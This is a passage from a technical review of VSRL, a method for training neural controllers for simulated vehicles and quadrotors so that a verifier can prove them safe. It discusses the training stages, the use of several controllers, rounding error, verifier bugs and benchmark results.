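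The reward can also drop. The instructions with the code include a rule to stop training when it drops significantly, but the published algorithm does not, because it never checks the reward between phases. The program saves a controller for each phase, so a user can go back to one from before the drop. The instructions do not define a significant drop. In the planar quadrotor task with fixed obstacles, the reward had a standard deviation of 20 over ten episodes, so the ten-episode average has a standard error of about 6, and a drop of a few points is weak evidence of a real decline.

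Passing several phases in a row easily can also be a warning. When the obstacles are fixed, a drone that just hovers will pass one phase after another, and its low reward will be the only sign of a problem.

The hardest failure to spot is an earlier step that no longer passes, as happened to cell B. If the code follows the published algorithm, a file for phase 20 without the "not_verified" label means only that step 20 passed. The instructions include a separate script that the user runs after training stops to check a chosen region. Checking every step after every few phases would be safer. The verifier already has to bound the networks at all the earlier steps to bound the latest one, so checking the earlier states as well should add fairly little work.

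*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule in one task, balancing a pole on a cart. The method repairs controllers that are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the speed above 0.3?". A retrained tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps, counting from step 1. An update that fixed step 90 but broke step 30 would fail this test. VSRL's buffer only penalises such an update, and a large enough gain elsewhere in the loss can outweigh the penalty.

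### Whether the stages help

Wu and colleagues present the horizon curriculum as one of VSRL's three main parts, but every VSRL controller they report was trained with it, so their experiments do not measure what it contributes. Their ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see how much each one matters, covers only the other two parts, bounding the horizon in segments and using several controllers.

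In the planar quadrotor task with fixed obstacles, the verifier could prove 50 steps safe on 97.6% of the start region for a single VSRL controller, and on 60.4% for the best controller from another method. The other methods don't train against the verifier's bounds, so the difference could come from the bounds, the stages or both.

The same problem affects the claim that VSRL keeps the reward high. It did so in four of the five tasks, but the stages may not be the reason, because training starts from a controller that already earns a high reward and the loss favors good performance throughout. The stages could still help by avoiding the large, uninformative penalties that a 50-step box would produce at the start. They could also do harm by tuning the controller to the first few steps in ways that later phases have to undo.

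A direct test would train the same pretrained controller in two ways, with the same loss and computing time. One run would add steps in stages, and the other would target all K steps from the beginning. Comparing the verified share of the start region and the reward would show what the stages contribute. A third run without the buffer would show what the memory of earlier steps contributes. The lane-following task would suit this test well because a single controller was enough there.

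Shen and Chou also lengthen the horizon in stages when they train dynamics models and controllers. They start with one step and add more on a logarithmic schedule, which normally means quickly at first and then more slowly. They do this because the reachable sets over a long horizon can be so large early in training that the loss becomes unstable. As they lengthen the horizon, they also shrink the box of starting states from a large initial radius to the target radius.

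Shrinking the starting radius as the horizon grows keeps the final boxes at a similar size throughout training. If boxes grow by 20% per step, a starting radius of 0.26 over one step and a radius of 0.05 over ten steps both lead to a half-width of about 0.31. Training for provably robust image classifiers usually changes the radius in the opposite direction, increasing it from zero to its full size. The radius is the main source of difficulty for a classifier because the network's depth is fixed, whereas in a control loop the depth grows with the horizon.

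VSRL has a rough counterpart to the shrinking radius. Its program can split the grid further in later phases, so the boxes for later steps can start from smaller cells. Together, these cells still cover the whole start region, so the final proof covers as many starts as before.

Shen and Chou also design their loss to handle very large boxes. They sum the widths of all the boxes, over every step and state variable, and penalise the logarithm of one plus that sum. If the sum is a million, the logarithm reduces the gradient by a factor of about a million but does not remove it, whereas clipping the loss at a maximum, as VSRL does, can remove it entirely. In their main experiments, training with the penalty on reachable sets produces much tighter sets than training without it, with only slightly worse performance. They do not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the penalty, so their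 results, like VSRL's, support the combination.

Before VSRL, Wu and Vorobeychik used a curriculum in a 2022 paper on making reinforcement learning robust to tampered observations. The difficulty in that curriculum depends on the size of the tampering, so its success is weak evidence that a curriculum based on the horizon would work.

Another part of VSRL's procedure, concentrating training on the states where verification fails, has better evidence. König and colleagues tested it. Their verifier follows the boxes forward to the first step at which one leaves the safe set. In the pole-balancing task, the program traces the unsafe part of that box back ten steps, to where the controller may still be able to recover. Half of the next round's training runs start from such regions and half from the ordinary start region. For comparison, they repeated the loop with every training run starting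 from the ordinary region.

They repaired each of 24 trees twice, with different random seeds. On average, the verifier could prove the original trees safe for 63.8 steps. With the failure regions, the average reached at least 85.1 steps after two rounds of training, while the comparison loop took ten rounds to reach that level. The final averages were at least 92.7 steps with failure regions and 85.2 without. These are lower limits because the verifier ran out of memory before it found a failure in 40 of the 48 runs with failure regions and 26 of the 48 without. In a second task, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs with failure regions ended with a proof for every start state, compared with 46 of 60 without.

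Both versions of the loop targeted the full 200 steps from the start, so the experiment does not test lengthening the horizon in stages. König and colleagues use the failing regions only as starting points for ordinary training runs, whereas VSRL also uses the gradient of the bounds to train the controller.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can lower a controller's return. In the pole-balancing task, the average return fell from 496 to 423 with the failure regions and to 477 without them. The medians were 492 and 500 respectively, so most controllers lost little or nothing and a minority became much worse. This is a reason to watch the reward in each run and go back to an earlier controller if the reward collapses. In the valley task, the average return rose from 84 to 92 both with and without the failure regions.

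König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because their training runs stopped at step 200, while the return covers up to 500 steps. Nothing in this training favors keeping the pole in a good position for step 201. VSRL should be less prone to this problem because its sampled runs continue past step k.

A curriculum can also run in the opposite direction. BaRC, which Ivanovic and colleagues published in 2019, starts training near the goal and uses backward reachable sets to move the start states gradually further away. It uses these sets to choose where the robot practises, not to verify the finished controller. Still, this order could help with obstacle avoidance. If a drone learns to pass the last post before it learns to approach it, it has already learned which approaches work. In VSRL's order, it learns the approach first and may have to relearn it when the post comes within the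 horizon.

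## Covering the remaining start states and checking the result

The horizon curriculum (Algorithm 1 in Wu and colleagues' paper) may leave some start cells unverified, either at the last step or, like cell B in the previous section, at an earlier one. Algorithm 2 finds these cells and trains additional controllers for them.

### Training a copy for each kind of failure

The program first verifies the controller over all K steps for the whole start region. It stores the cells that pass, together with the controller's weights, and then works on the rest:

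1. It groups the failing cells by the constraint they violate. With two obstacles there can be three groups: cells whose boxes overlap one obstacle, the other, or both.
2. For each group, it copies the controller and fine-tunes the copy on that group's cells, using Algorithm 1 again.
3. It verifies each copy over all K steps on its own group and stores the cells that pass with the copy's weights.
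4. It collects the cells that still fail and returns to item 1, stopping when there are none.

Suppose the start region has 1,000 cells and the original controller passes on 900. Of the other 100, 60 fail only at post A, 30 only at post B, and 10 at both. If the copies for these groups pass on 55, 30 and 4 cells, the four controllers together cover 989 cells, and the next round works on the remaining 11.

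Wu and colleagues group cells this way because one controller is more likely to fix failures of the same kind. For instance, drones that clip a post on their right all need to pass further left. With m constraints, there can be up to 2^m − 1 groups. The planar quadrotor task with fixed obstacles has seven constraints (five obstacles, a floor and a tilt limit), so it could have up to 127 groups. Wu and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, because a pretrained controller rarely violates several constraints at once.

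In the pseudocode, every copy starts from the original controller's weights, even in later rounds, but the instructions that Wu and colleagues released with their code allow training on a group to resume from any saved controller. The pseudocode also checks each copy only on its own group. Trying every stored controller on every remaining cell before training another would be worthwhile, since a copy trained to avoid post A may also fix some failures at post B.

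At the start of a run, the program looks up the cell that contains the start state and loads the controller stored with it. That controller runs for the whole episode. The proof for a cell applies only when one controller runs for all K steps, so switching controllers at step 10 could produce a trajectory the verifier never bounded.

The lookup also depends on an accurate reading of the start state. In the planar quadrotor tasks, the smallest cells are 0.0125 units wide, so a small sensor error could make the lookup select a neighbouring cell's controller. VSRL rules this out by assuming exact readings. For a real drone, the designer could verify each controller on its cell enlarged by the largest possible sensor error.

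### Why several controllers are easier to find than one

A single controller must work from every start state, whereas with several controllers each start state needs only one that works:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one controller:}\quad & \exists\,\theta\;\;\forall s_0\in S_0:\ \pi_\theta \text{ is safe from } s_0 \text{ for } K \text{ steps},\\
\text{several:}\quad & \forall s_0\in S_0\;\;\exists\,\theta\in\Theta:\ \pi_\theta \text{ is safe from } s_0 \text{ for } K \text{ steps}.
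\end{aligned}
$$

Here Θ is the set of stored weights. Any controller that meets the first condition also meets the second, but not the other way round.

Using several controllers also prevents an update that fixes one cell from invalidating the proof for another. Cells that have already passed keep their own controller with its weights fixed, so a copy can perform worse on those cells without affecting the proof.

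Two controllers can sometimes do what no single controller can. A ReLU network is continuous, so a small enough change in the start state changes the drone's position at any given step only slightly. Suppose all the drones from a start region draw level with a post at step 20, with the leftmost passing it on the left and the rightmost on the right. Their sideways positions at that step then cover every value in between, so some start state leads into the post. To avoid this, a single controller has to send every drone round the same side or hold some of them back. With two controllers, the lookup can switch from one side to the other at the border between two cells.

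Saving controllers in this way ensures that the verified share of the start region never falls from one round to the next. Wu and colleagues describe this as guaranteed incremental improvement, though the share may not rise. The loop has no limit on rounds and is not guaranteed to end. Some start states may have no safe controller. For example, a drone that approaches a wall at 2 units per second and can brake at 10 units per second squared needs 0.2 units to stop, so it will hit the wall if it starts 0.1 units away with no room to turn. In other cells, a safe controller may exist, but training may not find it, or the bounds may stay too loose to verify it even at the smallest permitted cell width. A practical program therefore needs a limit on rounds, after which the designer can restrict the start region to the cells that passed.

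### What the additional controllers achieve

Wu and colleagues compared the share of the start region they could verify with one controller and with several.

| Task | Steps (K) | Verified with one controller | Verified with several | Controllers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 100% | not needed | 1 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 | 99.0% | 100% | 2 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 97.6% | 100% | 4 |
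| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 96.9% | 100% | 2 |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 74.7% | 100% | not reported |

A larger gap does not always take more extra controllers to close. In the planar quadrotor tasks, closing a 2.4-point gap with fixed obstacles took three extra controllers, while closing a 3.1-point gap with moving obstacles took one. This is consistent with the idea that the number depends more on how many kinds of failure there are than on how many cells fail.

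The extra controllers matter most for the 3D quadrotor, where a single controller left a quarter of the start region unverified. It is hard to judge how well the approach would scale to harder tasks without knowing how many controllers this one used. Two would be a modest addition, but hundreds would suggest that the method was solving the problem almost cell by cell.

The comparison also mixes two effects, because the copies receive both extra training and extra freedom. Giving the single controller the same extra training on the failing cells would show how much of the gap it could close.

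### The final check

A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier examined, so the final check has to come after all training has ended. Algorithm 2 includes most of the work. A designer who wants others to be able to rely on the result could organise it as follows:

1. Freeze the weights of F and of every controller, and save the files. If the program clips the actions to what the motors can deliver, the loop that the verifier bounds must include the clipping.
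2. Confirm that the stored cells cover the start region. If the program made the cells by halving larger ones, it can trace every halving and check that neither half is missing. Comparing total volumes is not enough, because an overlap could hide a gap.
3. Bound each cell's states at every step from 1 to K, using the controller stored with that cell. Compare each box with the unsafe set at that step, including limits on speed and tilt and the current positions of any moving obstacles.
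4. Split any cell that fails and check its parts. Report those that still fail at the splitting limit as unverified.
5. Simulate runs from the verified cells and use gradients to search for failures. One unsafe run of K steps or fewer from a verified cell means that there is an error in the software or in the check.
6. Record the start region, the unsafe set, the step length and K, along with the verifier's version, settings, number format and tolerances.

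Tolerances need recording because they can let a slightly false property pass. In a stability example from Li and colleagues, a quantity that should be negative passes if it is below 0.000001. A similar tolerance in a collision check would let a box overlap an obstacle by a tiny amount, and the designer could compensate by making the obstacles slightly larger.

Rounding the reported percentage could also hide a failure, so Wu and colleagues drop all digits after the first decimal place. A result of 99.97% appears as 99.9%, and only a result with no failures appears as 100.0%.

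### Rounding error

Verifiers of this kind prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In single precision, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations can vary between machines, and even between runs on one machine, so the results can differ too. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations despite such differences, lists the order of sums, the merging of operations and the scheduling of parallel work among their causes.

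This creates a gap between what *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Interval arithmetic achieves theoretical soundness by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. Its bounds also contain the deployed program's output if the verifier knows which order of operations gives the smallest or largest result, but in general it does not.

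To show that the gap can matter, Szász and colleagues built classifiers with hidden behaviour triggered by the order or precision of the calculations. Such a classifier can pass verification and then give completely different answers on a particular machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

An attacker builds these networks, so the result matters most to someone who receives a controller from a supplier they do not trust. In an ordinary controller, rounding errors are usually tiny, and we can treat them like the model errors discussed earlier. If rounding changes each next state by at most 0.000001 and L = 1.05, the total error after 50 steps is about 0.0002 units, while the obstacles are 0.1 units wide.

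Even an error this small could invalidate a proof in which a box barely clears an obstacle, and VSRL's training does not enforce a margin. Enlarging the obstacles by 0.001 units in the final check would cover the error in this example if the designer has a proven limit on the rounding at each step. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within a known bound and so allow practically sound verification.

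### Bugs in verifiers

Wu and colleagues say that their algorithm is sound because it uses alpha,beta-CROWN, a sound verifier. That is true of the mathematics, but a program that implements it can still contain mistakes.

Such mistakes are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. At the 2023 verification competition, the team behind Marabou reported proofs for every problem in an image-recognition set, and no other team found a counterexample. The organisers later attributed the false proofs, in their report, to problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

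In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test problems with known answers. They trained networks to misclassify certain planted inputs while resisting the attack algorithms that usually find such errors, and discarded any planted error that a stronger attack could find. The final set has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims a proof for any of those instances must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in the verifiers alpha,beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Huan Zhang, who co-wrote VSRL and helped develop CROWN, also co-wrote this study.

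The alpha,beta-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for the 2025 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes this version's networks as simple and built from standard operations, and every instance has a counterexample.

The tests used classifiers, not control loops, so the bugs do not show that any VSRL proof is wrong. But the bugs are a good reason to record the verifier's version, so that users can later tell whether a known bug affects a proof. Checking the result with a second verifier would give independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues also mention verifiers that produce a proof for other software to check, though each of these works only with its own base verifier.

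The designer can also test the verifier by planting a failure in the control loop. They simulate one run from a cell that the verifier has passed, then put a new obstacle exactly where the drone is at step 20. The cell is now unsafe, so if the verifier still passes it, there is a bug. This test takes little time and covers the same layers, splitting rules and obstacle checks as the real proof.

### What ten million successful runs can show

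The first section gave a 95% confidence limit of about 3 failures in 10 million for Wu and colleagues' sampled runs. It follows from the probability that n random starts all succeed, which is $(1-p)^n$ if a fraction p of start states lead to a failure. Setting this to 5% with n = 10 million gives the limit:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{10^7}.$$

The runs are still compatible with a lower failure rate that is not zero.

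With many state variables, a tiny fraction of the start region can still span much of each variable's range. If the failing states made up 3 in 10 million of the region and formed a box covering the same share of every variable's range, the box could span 8% of each range for the planar quadrotor, which has six variables, and nearly 29% for the 3D quadrotor, which has twelve.

A search that follows gradients towards unsafe states is better than random sampling at finding rare failures, but it can still miss them. Such searches missed the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues planted in their benchmark. Because these counterexamples were planted, the benchmark does not show how common hidden failures are in ordinary networks.

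The failure rate also applies only to start states drawn the same way as the samples. If an operator always launches the drone from one spot in the failing region, the drone may crash on every flight. An adversary who can choose the start state needs to find only one that fails.

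## Results on driving and quadrotor tasks

Wu and colleagues tested VSRL on two driving tasks and three drone tasks, all in simulation. The scores below come from the November 2024 revision of their paper, which compares VSRL with six other safe reinforcement learning methods. No other team seems to have published a rerun. Ma and colleagues used similar lane-following and quadrotor tasks in 2026, but they changed the settings and did not include VSRL.

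### The five tasks

Each episode lasts 500 steps. Angles in the start regions are in radians.

| Task | State variables | Start region | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | offset from lane centre ±0.5, heading ±0.2, speed 0 to 0.5 | offset beyond 0.7, heading beyond 45°, speed above 5 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | both position coordinates ±0.5, heading ±0.2, speed 0 to 0.1 | five moving squares, heading beyond 90°, speed above 5 |
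| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | horizontal position ±0.5, all others ±0.1 | five rectangles, height below −0.2, tilt beyond 60° |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | same as above | five moving squares, same height and tilt limits |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | positions in a box of 1 × 0.2 × 0.2, all others ±0.05 | five boxes, one of which represents the ground |

In lane following, the car must stay in the centre of the lane and hold a target speed. In the other four tasks, the vehicle must reach a goal. The 3D quadrotor's episode also ends early if the drone rolls or pitches more than 60 degrees.

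The coordinates that Wu and colleagues list show how much obstacle avoidance each task requires. In vehicle avoidance, the goal is at (1, 2), and a straight line to it from (−0.5, 0.5) runs through the square that starts at (0, 1), so the car has to go around. In the planar task with fixed obstacles, the goal is at (0.6, 0.6), and the straight line from every start position misses all five rectangles, though sometimes by only about 0.06 units. A drone has to tilt before it can move sideways, so it can't follow that line exactly, but it doesn't need a detour. In the version with moving obstacles, a square near (−0.1, 0.3) blocks the straight path from some start positions at the left end of the region.

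The moving obstacles are slow. In the planar task, they travel between 0.1 and 0.32 units over 500 steps, so none moves more than about 0.03 units during the 50 steps that the proof covers. In vehicle avoidance, the fastest moves about 0.1 units in 50 steps, which is its own width. The proofs therefore cover nearly stationary obstacles, and the evidence about larger movements comes from sampled runs.

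The proofs also appear to treat the planar drone as a point. Its equations use a gravity of 9.81, so one unit of length is a metre, and its arms are 0.25 metres long. The narrowest obstacles are 0.1 metres wide, which is too narrow to include an allowance for the arms. For a real drone of this size, a designer would have to enlarge every obstacle, which would make the task much harder.

In the 3D task, the drone starts 0.05 to 0.25 units above the ground and must climb to a goal at the origin. The other four boxes stand to the sides, not between the start region and the goal. The main difficulty is probably keeping a drone with 12 state variables upright and off the ground.

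The published coordinates for this task also seem to contain a mistake. One box occupies x from 0.5 to 0.6 at heights of −0.4 to −0.3, and the start region extends to x = 0.5 at the same heights, so the two touch. A drone can start on the shared face with a speed of 0.05 towards the box, and one step later it would be 0.001 units inside the box. Avoiding this would require a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but the drone's starting tilt of at most 0.05 radians gives only about 0.5 at hovering thrust.

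About one start state in 8,000 would lead into the box in this way, so ten million sampled runs should include about 1,250 failures at the first step. Wu and colleagues report no failures and a proof for the whole region. The most likely explanation is that the coordinates in their appendix differ slightly from those used in the experiment. Anyone repeating the task would need to resolve this first, because no method can reach 100% with the printed coordinates.

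### The measures and the six other methods

Wu and colleagues score every method in four ways:

- Verified-K is the share of the start region for which the verifier proves K steps safe. K is the longest horizon that VSRL reached in that task.
- Verified-Max is the largest number of steps for which the proof covers the entire start region.
- Emp-k is the share of the ten million sampled runs that stay safe for k steps, reported for k = K and k = 500.
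- Average reward is the mean over ten full episodes, with the standard deviation.

Four of the other methods build on the constrained Markov decision process, and two use ideas from control theory:

- PPO-Lag uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the controller, and adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour whose weight rises while costs exceed their limit.
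- PPO-PID adjusts that weight with a proportional–integral–derivative rule, which responds to the size of the excess, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
- CAP trains with a learned model of the dynamics and adapts its penalty during training.
- MBPPO combines a learned model with constrained PPO.
- CBF-RL uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state a safety value and restricts actions so that this value cannot fall below zero.
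- RESPO estimates from sampled runs which states lead to a violation, and trains the controller to avoid them.

None of the six trains against a verifier's bounds. RESPO's "reachability" is a learned estimate and carries no proof.

### The scores

The table sets VSRL beside the best other method on each measure.

| Task | Verified-K (%) | Verified-Max (steps) | Emp-500 (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
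| Lane following, K = 80 | 100.0 against 99.8 (RESPO) | 80 against 8 (PPO-PID, MBPPO) | 100.0 against 99.9 (all six) | 214 against 383 (RESPO) |
| Vehicle avoidance, K = 50 | 100.0 against 82.6 (MBPPO) | 50 against 13 (CAP) | 100.0 against 94.2 (MBPPO) | 401 against 393 (CAP) |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed, K = 50 | 100.0 against 60.4 (RESPO) | 50 against 14 (RESPO) | 100.0 against 99.9 (RESPO) | 401 against 411 (PPO-PID) |
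| Planar quadrotor, moving, K = 50 | 100.0 against 57.1 (CAP) | 50 against 8 (CAP) | 100.0 against 99.7 (PPO-Lag, PPO-PID) | 364 against 374 (MBPPO) |
| 3D quadrotor, K = 15 | 100.0 against 41.1 (MBPPO) | 15 against 4 (CAP) | 100.0 against 88.3 (PPO-PID) | 122 against 145 (PPO-PID) |

VSRL leads on every safety measure in every task, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. In lane following, its verified horizon is ten times as long as the best alternative's, yet RESPO's controller passes the same 80-step check on 99.8% of the start region.

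Both figures are correct because Verified-Max depends only on the worst cell. The verifier can prove safety for 80 steps for nearly all of RESPO's cells, but at least one fails at step 8, so RESPO's Verified-Max is 7. The two measures can rank methods differently. In vehicle avoidance, CAP has a higher Verified-Max than MBPPO (13 steps against 6), but MBPPO has a larger share of the region verified for 50 steps (82.6% against 73.3%). In the 3D task, MBPPO's Verified-Max is 1 step, although its controller passes all 15 steps on 41.1% of the region, more than any other rival.

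Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that VSRL's horizons are up to an order of magnitude longer than those of the other methods. That ratio comes from lane following, where the other methods leave the smallest part of the region unverified. In the remaining tasks, the ratio is between 3.6 and 6.3, but VSRL's lead in Verified-K is much larger than in lane following. I would put more weight on that lead.

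The choice of K also favours VSRL, because Wu and colleagues chose the longest horizon their method could reach. At K = 10, RESPO would score 100% on the planar task with fixed obstacles. A graph of the verified share at every horizon would keep the comparison from depending on one value of K.

### What happened to the reward

VSRL lost the most reward in lane following, where it earned 44% less than RESPO and 34% less than PPO-Lag, the lowest-scoring rival. At each step, the car earns $e^{-d}$, where d is its distance from the ideal state of being centred, pointing straight ahead and moving at the target speed. A perfect episode would earn 500. RESPO earned about 383, which is what a car would earn by staying at a distance of 0.27 throughout, and VSRL earned about 214, which corresponds to a distance of 0.85.

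The car can't be 0.85 units from the lane centre, because the limit is 0.7 and no sampled run broke it. The gap in reward seems more likely to come from speed. A slower car drifts less far sideways in each step, so its boxes grow more slowly and are easier to verify. If bound training taught the car to drive 0.85 units per second too slowly but otherwise perfectly, it would earn almost exactly the reward that VSRL did. This is only a guess, which each controller's average speed and lane offset would help to test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the drop in reward but don't explain it.

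In vehicle avoidance, VSRL has the highest average reward, 401 compared with 393 for CAP. The 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, because CAP's reward had a standard deviation of 35 between episodes, which gives a ten-episode average a standard error of about 11. VSRL's 10-point deficit in the planar task with fixed obstacles could also easily be due to chance, since both methods varied by 20 points or more. On that task, RESPO came closest to VSRL in safety but earned a reward of only 339.

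With moving obstacles, VSRL's 10-point deficit is more than four times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is less than 3% of the reward. The gap is larger on the 3D quadrotor task, where VSRL's average of 122 is 16% below PPO-PID's 145, and the difference is nearly four times its standard error. Five of the six other methods earned more reward than VSRL on this task. Wu and colleagues describe VSRL's reward as comparable to or better than the others' in every task except lane following, which seems generous for the 3D quadrotor. However, PPO-PID's controller failed in nearly 12% of sampled runs, so VSRL may earn less partly because it avoids such failures.

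These standard errors measure variation between episodes of one trained controller. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different controllers when the random seed changes, and Wu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. Retraining every method could therefore erase or reverse small differences in reward.

### Loose bounds or real crashes

When a proof fails for a rival controller, the sampled runs help show whether the bounds are loose or the controller is actually unsafe. If a start state is neither verified nor seen to fail, the bounds may be loose, or the state may share a cell with one that does fail. The next table divides start states into verified, seen to fail, and neither for the method with the highest Verified-K in each task.

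| Task and method | Verified (%) | Failed within K steps (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following, RESPO | 99.8 | under 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Vehicle avoidance, MBPPO | 82.6 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed, RESPO | 60.4 | under 0.1 | 39.5 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving, CAP | 57.1 | 0.8 | 42.1 |
| 3D quadrotor, MBPPO | 41.1 | 24.6 | 34.3 |

In the planar tasks, almost all of the gap is in the last column. An extreme example is CAP's controller for fixed obstacles, which stayed safe in 99.5% of sampled runs, although the verifier could not prove it safe over 50 steps for any measurable part of the region. The comparison mainly shows that VSRL's controllers are easier to verify. That is a real achievement, since some users need a proof, but it is not evidence that the other controllers fly dangerously.

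Real failures matter much more in the other two obstacle tasks. In vehicle avoidance, between 6% and 12% of the competing methods' runs failed. Every method's score was the same after 50 steps as after 500, so almost all of those failures happened within the horizon that VSRL verified. In the 3D task, between 11% and 36% of runs failed within the first 15 steps (0.3 seconds), so a better verifier could not have proved those starting states safe.

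Even in the tasks where failures were rare, every rival method had at least one unsafe run within K steps, since a score truncated to 99.9% is below 100%. Even a perfect verifier therefore could not have certified any of these controllers for K steps over the whole start region, but it might have certified them for much longer than the published horizons. If RESPO's earliest lane-following failure came at step 60, for instance, its true safe horizon could be as long as 59 steps, and the published figure of 7 would mostly reflect loose bounds. Reporting each method's earliest failing step would narrow the range of possible horizons without requiring new simulations.

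VSRL had another advantage because it could use several controllers while each rival had one, but its lead in Verified-K did not depend on this. With a single controller, as the previous section described, it still verified between 74.7% and 99.0% of the region in the four obstacle tasks, well above the best rival in each.

Controller size could matter more. Larger networks usually have looser bounds, and Wu and colleagues do not report whether all seven methods used networks of the same size. They also give VSRL extra training after its controller already works. A fairer test would give every method the same total training time and the same amount of computation for splitting its start region.

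### Experiments that would strengthen the results

The most useful addition would be scores on all four measures for the pretrained controller that VSRL starts from. It has the same network and early training as the finished controller, so comparing the two would show how much the later training lengthened the verified horizon and reduced both crashes and reward. At present, readers have to infer these effects from methods that differ from VSRL in several ways.

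The comparison also includes no other method that uses reachable sets or verifier bounds during training. The results show, as expected, that training for verification produces controllers that are easier to verify than those from ordinary safe reinforcement learning, but they do not show that VSRL does this better than another method with the same aim. They also do not isolate the effect of the horizon curriculum.

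Wu and colleagues also report no separate results for the original equations. Anyone with the controllers could run the same ten million starts through the equations and count the failures. Even a few hundred failures would show that the model's errors were large enough to matter, though a count close to zero would not extend the proof to the equations.

None of the five tasks has been tried on a physical vehicle in this work. Evidence from another robot shows why simulation scores may be a poor guide to performance on a real one. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to cross a room with eight obstacles. They limited the average cost in the worst 10% of episodes, rather than in all episodes. After training, they used a verifier to compute bounds on the actions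 the controller could choose at each visited state if its observations contained small errors. They then simulated nine actions within those bounds and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision before the next decision.

In simulation, their robot collided in 1.7% of episodes, and 99.1% of the states it visited passed the check. In 500 trials with a physical robot, the collision rate rose to 8.0%, but the share of states that passed stayed almost the same, at 99.2%, so the check did not reflect the increase. He and colleagues attribute the physical robot's lower success rate to sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands.

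In their other results, a higher verification score did not always mean fewer collisions. An unconstrained controller trained with TD3, a standard algorithm, passed the check in 98.4% of states and collided in 15% of episodes. A controller that limited average cost passed in 97.4% of states but collided in 4% of episodes. One bad state is enough to cause a crash, so a controller can pass in almost all states and still crash in many episodes. He and colleagues state that their check examines one step at a time and does not prove the closed loop safe. VSRL's proof covers the closed loop, which avoids the averaging problem, but its model, like theirs, omits sensor noise and delays.

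### How the tasks compare with established benchmarks

Wu and colleagues built their own versions of the five tasks, using dynamics from earlier work. Standard benchmarks would make the results easier to compare, but each existing suite covers only part of the problem.

The closest competition on the verification side is ARCH-COMP, which has held a yearly event for neural control systems since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The organisers supply the controllers and the equations of motion, and each tool tries to prove or refute a stated property. All the tools run on the same hardware, and the organisers do not rank them.

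One of these benchmarks, called unicycle, is a useful comparison for vehicle avoidance. Both describe a car by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, and both involve 50 control decisions. The start regions are very different:

| | Unicycle (ARCH-COMP) | Vehicle avoidance (VSRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Start region, position | 0.05 × 0.05 | 1 × 1 |
| Start region, heading and speed | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.1 |
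| Dynamics | equations in continuous time, with a small disturbance | neural model in discrete time, no disturbance |
| Controller | supplied, one hidden layer of 500 neurons | trained to suit the verifier |
| Property | reach a target region within 10 seconds | avoid unsafe states for 50 steps |

VSRL's start region has 160,000 times the volume of the ARCH-COMP one. It has to be split into far more cells, but each cell is easier to bound because the dynamics model is small and the controllers are specially trained. The ARCH-COMP tool has to follow the true equations between decisions and handle a controller that someone else trained. Neither result implies the other, and the larger start region does not mean that VSRL solved a harder version of the same problem.

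Other ARCH-COMP benchmarks have similar horizons. In the cruise-control task, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. The controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so this task also has 50 steps. In one version of a task where the controller must stabilise a cart on a spring, it makes 20 decisions over 20 seconds. VSRL's planar quadrotor task has 50 steps that cover one second, compared with ten seconds for the unicycle's 50 steps.

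Sasaki and colleagues note that one tool, immrax, assumes the controller updates its action continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each action fixed until the next decision. The results for immrax therefore apply to a slightly different control loop, even on shared benchmarks.

The ARCH-COMP tools could still provide a valuable check on VSRL if someone used them to try to prove the same obstacle constraints for the finished quadrotor controllers and the original equations. A successful proof would not rely on the neural dynamics model and would also cover the motion between steps. Huan Zhang, who co-created VSRL, also co-develops CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the 2026 round. The 12-variable drone might be too hard for CROWN-Reach over the full start region, but verifying a few cells of that region would be informative.

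Safety Gymnasium, a suite for safe reinforcement learning that Ji and colleagues introduced in 2023, supplies simulated tasks in which a program trains its own controller. It records reward and safety cost separately, which makes it useful for comparing learning methods. To prove anything about such a task, however, a designer would first need a dynamics model that a verifier can handle. This could be difficult because some of the robots have dozens of observed variables.

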